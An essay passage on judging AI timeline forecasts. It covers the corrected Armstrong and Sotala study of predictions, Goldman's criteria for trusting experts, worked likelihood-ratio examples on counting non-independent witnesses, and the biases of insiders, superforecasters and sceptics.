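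Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he infected them. Programmers who use AI have a milder version of this problem. They see the code appear quickly, but they never see the same task done without AI. This may explain why weeks of practice did so little to correct the programmers' judgment in METR's trial.

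Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends on how consistent the evidence is, not how good it is. People can become very sure of something from several weak pieces of evidence that all repeat the same thing. This is a particular danger inside a company, where staff may hear about one promising result from five colleagues. A prediction therefore deserves no extra weight because it comes with the words "for sure", which Elon Musk used about a prediction for 2026 that has almost certainly failed.

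These conditions apply to intuition. When a forecaster extends a published trend, others can check the calculation, so the forecaster's experience matters less.

### The study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They argued that experts should be bad at predicting such dates, mainly because they get no feedback, and reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

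That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016) found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of an argument or a model. This could misclassify both non-experts who quoted an expert and experts who gave reasons. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

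Armstrong then produced a new breakdown, which Grace published. It covers few predictions, but the groups no longer look alike:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general AI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already believed it would succeed. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that drawing on a group selected for optimism makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and that predictions volunteered in public are up to a decade earlier than those given in surveys. Together, these effects could account for the whole gap between the company leaders' dates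 around 2027 and the expert panel's median of 2050. But the guesses were made when most predictions were decades away, so they don't justify automatically adding twenty years to a forecast for next year.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that the broader conclusion holds without the faulty comparison. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, many earlier predictions had failed, and experts still lacked feedback. This is good evidence against relying on any one expert's date, but weaker evidence against relying on the median, which can be about right even when most individual dates are far off.

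### How a novice can choose between experts

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that someone who can't judge a question directly could reasonably use to trust one expert over another: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

Track records may be the best evidence for judging experts, because anyone may later be able to check an answer that only experts can work out today. Goldman's example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone there that day could confirm. Benchmark forecasts can be checked in the same way, but sooner. However, Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting still has too few resolved predictions to show who is well calibrated, and the results of the 2022 tournament gave no reason to trust people's forecasts for 2100 because they had predicted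 the next year's scores well.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A favourable report is therefore less informative when a drug company funded it, though the company-funded reports weren't necessarily wrong, since companies may pay mostly for studies of their most promising drugs. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because the other experts an outsider might consult also have it.

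Outsiders usually can't assess a technical argument, but they can see whether an expert answers the other side's objections. Kaplan did well on this test when he used OpenAI's own figures to argue that loss was a poor basis for a safety limit. Pachocki also did well, because he had already conceded most of the measure's weaknesses. The test can mislead outsiders who mistake fluency for knowledge, which is a risk with AI executives because they get a lot of practice at interviews.

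Credentials show that other experts think someone has mastered a field's methods. An award for work on neural networks is a good reason to trust its winner about neural networks, but it is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting, which, as 80,000 Hours notes, differs from the skill needed for research.

### Counting witnesses

Agreement among experts is only as informative as their independence. Goldman shows this with the same likelihood ratios that apply to a single statement. If *H* is the claim, and *X* and *Y* are two people's statements that it is true, then

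$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction measures what the second person adds. If that person would be as likely to agree with the first whether or not the claim was true, the fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. This applies not only to a blind follower but also to someone who agrees only 40% of the time, if it is 40% in both cases.

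The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory's rate of progress has doubled, which is odds of 0.25. The laboratory's leader would announce a doubling with probability 0.9 if it had happened and 0.6 if it hadn't. An independent inspector would report one with probability 0.7 if it had happened and 0.1 if it hadn't.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the rate has doubled |
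|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| The leader's announcement | 0.25 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 0.375 | 27% |
| The announcement and the inspection | 0.375 × (0.7 / 0.1) = 2.625 | 72% |
| Five leaders' announcements, wrongly counted as independent | 0.25 × (0.9 / 0.6)⁵ ≈ 1.9 | about 65% |

If the other four leaders only repeat conclusions drawn from the same evidence, the probability should still be 27% after hearing all five. Counting their claims as separate evidence would multiply the odds by about 7.6, more than the inspection does. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the same kind of mistake would turn a likelihood ratio of 3.7 into 65.

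Real leaders are probably somewhere in between, since they run different companies and see different models. If each of the other four contributes a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the probability rises to about 35%. The companies' spending isn't independent evidence either. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending and their forecasts reinforce each other. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears losing to a rival, whatever it believes about timelines.

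How strongly the inspection supports a doubling depends mostly on the probability that it would report one by mistake. If the inspectors relied on the laboratory's own data and the data were misleading, that probability might be 0.3 instead of 0.1. The probability of a doubling, given the combined evidence, would then be only 47%. METR's inspection of Anthropic has this weakness because it relied on the company's records.

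On the same invented numbers, a leader's failure to announce a doubling when given the chance would be more informative than an announcement. The odds would fall to a quarter of their starting value, taking the probability from 20% to about 6%. This is why Google DeepMind's finding of no significant overall acceleration and Pachocki's statement that automation played only a minor part in OpenAI's faster pretraining deserve extra weight.

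### Arguments about deferring to insiders

Insiders know things that outsiders can't, and this has made some of their estimates more accurate. Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had accelerated its research was closer to METR's finding than careful outside forecasts were. 80,000 Hours also ranks company leaders among the people who have been most right about recent progress, though it finds they have been too optimistic in the past. By contrast, published AI researchers expected in 2022 that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

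The best reply to the argument that insiders have private information is that they often disagree with one another. OpenAI's employees and its chief executive gave opposite impressions of pretraining in 2024, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of their speed-up came from AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about dates. Private information is also less useful for forecasts further into the future. Someone who has used a model that will be released in three months knows a lot about AI next spring, but not much more than anyone else about AI in 2040.

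People often accuse insiders of exaggerating, and money is only one possible reason. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many researchers sincerely believe their own predictions. They blame the field's culture, starting with its central belief that the same general methods can solve any learning problem, given enough examples. People who believe this tend to overlook differences between problems. Many also spent years hearing that neural networks would never work, proved the doubters wrong, and now dismiss new objections as more of the same.

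The essay adds that technologists often regard doctors or social workers as people who label data, and so know little about the jobs they expect AI to take over. Machine learning also developed in businesses such as online advertising, where mistakes do little harm. Researchers there got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a benchmark.

These explanations are plausible, and the last one anticipates the gap between benchmarks and everyday work that Naam later measured. But AI as Normal Technology concedes that deep learning researchers have a history of proving sceptics wrong, and that their method is more general than its predecessors. The essay said general methods worked best in narrow settings, such as chess and specific vision and language tasks, and language models have since gone far beyond those. Most experts' forecasts of benchmark scores were also too low,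 whereas a culture of overconfidence should have made them too high.

Even if people would make a claim whether or not it was true, that is no reason to think it false. Anthropic's report of August 2026 was an understatement, so an outsider who had automatically discounted it would have moved further from the truth.

### Superforecasters and one's own judgement

Some outsiders turn to superforecasters to avoid the insiders' biases. Critics usually object that many superforecasters know little about AI and so base their forecasts on how slowly earlier technologies changed the world. That comparison helps only if AI resembles those technologies, which is the point in dispute. Superforecasters' forecasts for benchmarks in 2022 were worse than the experts', and 80,000 Hours notes that their forecasts of how much computing developers would use for training also proved wrong.

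Many important questions about AI are only partly technical. Whether AI will have replaced most accountants by 2035 depends on law, business habits and politics as well as on models, and nobody has a proven record on all of these. More technical knowledge also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Samotsvety's forecasters had engaged much more deeply with AI than most superforecasters, yet they still badly underestimated progress on MATH. In the expert panel's survey of spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. Technical knowledge probably matters most for questions that developers can affect directly through training, such as next year's benchmark scores.

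Criticism of experts can also lead to misplaced trust in oneself. Someone may reject company leaders because they have money at stake, academics because they are too specialised, and superforecasters because they don't understand AI. That person is then left with their own opinion, which seems more reliable only because nobody has checked their track record or biases as closely.

The best argument against always deferring to experts is that someone has to examine the evidence directly. If everyone defers, opinions spread without anyone adding information, and agreement among a hundred people may provide no more evidence than one person's opinion. One way to avoid this is to keep two estimates. A person can form the first from the arguments alone and share it, which gives others something new to consider. The person can then adjust it for what better-informed people think and use the result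 to make decisions.

### The same questions for sceptics

Sceptics, like people who claim acceleration, choose the scales on which they measure progress. Constantin first measured progress in image recognition by accuracy, Ge and colleagues measured errors in raw hours, and Naam emphasises 80% reliability over 50%. Each choice favoured the sceptical conclusion, though each can be defended. A result is more convincing if the analyst chose the scale before seeing the data.

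Reputation can affect sceptics as much as money affects companies. A writer known for doubting AI has readers who expect more doubt, and would be embarrassed to announce a change of mind. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their essay on overconfidence that public confusion about AI motivated their book, so they have a professional stake in the subject, though a much smaller one than the companies have. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* includes the well-known AI critics Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle among its five case studies, and concludes that experts are generally overconfident.

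The likelihood ratio applies to sceptics' denials as well as to experts' claims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a habitual critic has a 95% chance of denying that progress has doubled if it hasn't, and an 80% chance if it has. The denial should lower an outsider's estimate that progress has doubled from 20% to only about 17%. Now suppose that an analyst who expected a doubling has a 90% chance of reporting none if there was none, and a 30% chance if there was one. That report should lower the same estimate from 20% to about 8%. METR's report on Anthropic gained credibility in this way, because its team had not expected the acceleration it found.

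Sceptics' arguments also deserve more weight when they rest on independent evidence. Several critics who cite the same trial or chart add little evidence beyond it. For example, METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025 is still one result, however many people repeat it.

Sceptical analyses more often rest on data anyone can examine, which is an important advantage. Constantin's images, Ge and colleagues' curves and Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet were all open to correction, and readers or later results corrected them. Comparing the two sides by counting known mistakes is therefore risky, because a company that keeps its evidence private may have made just as many without anyone outside knowing.
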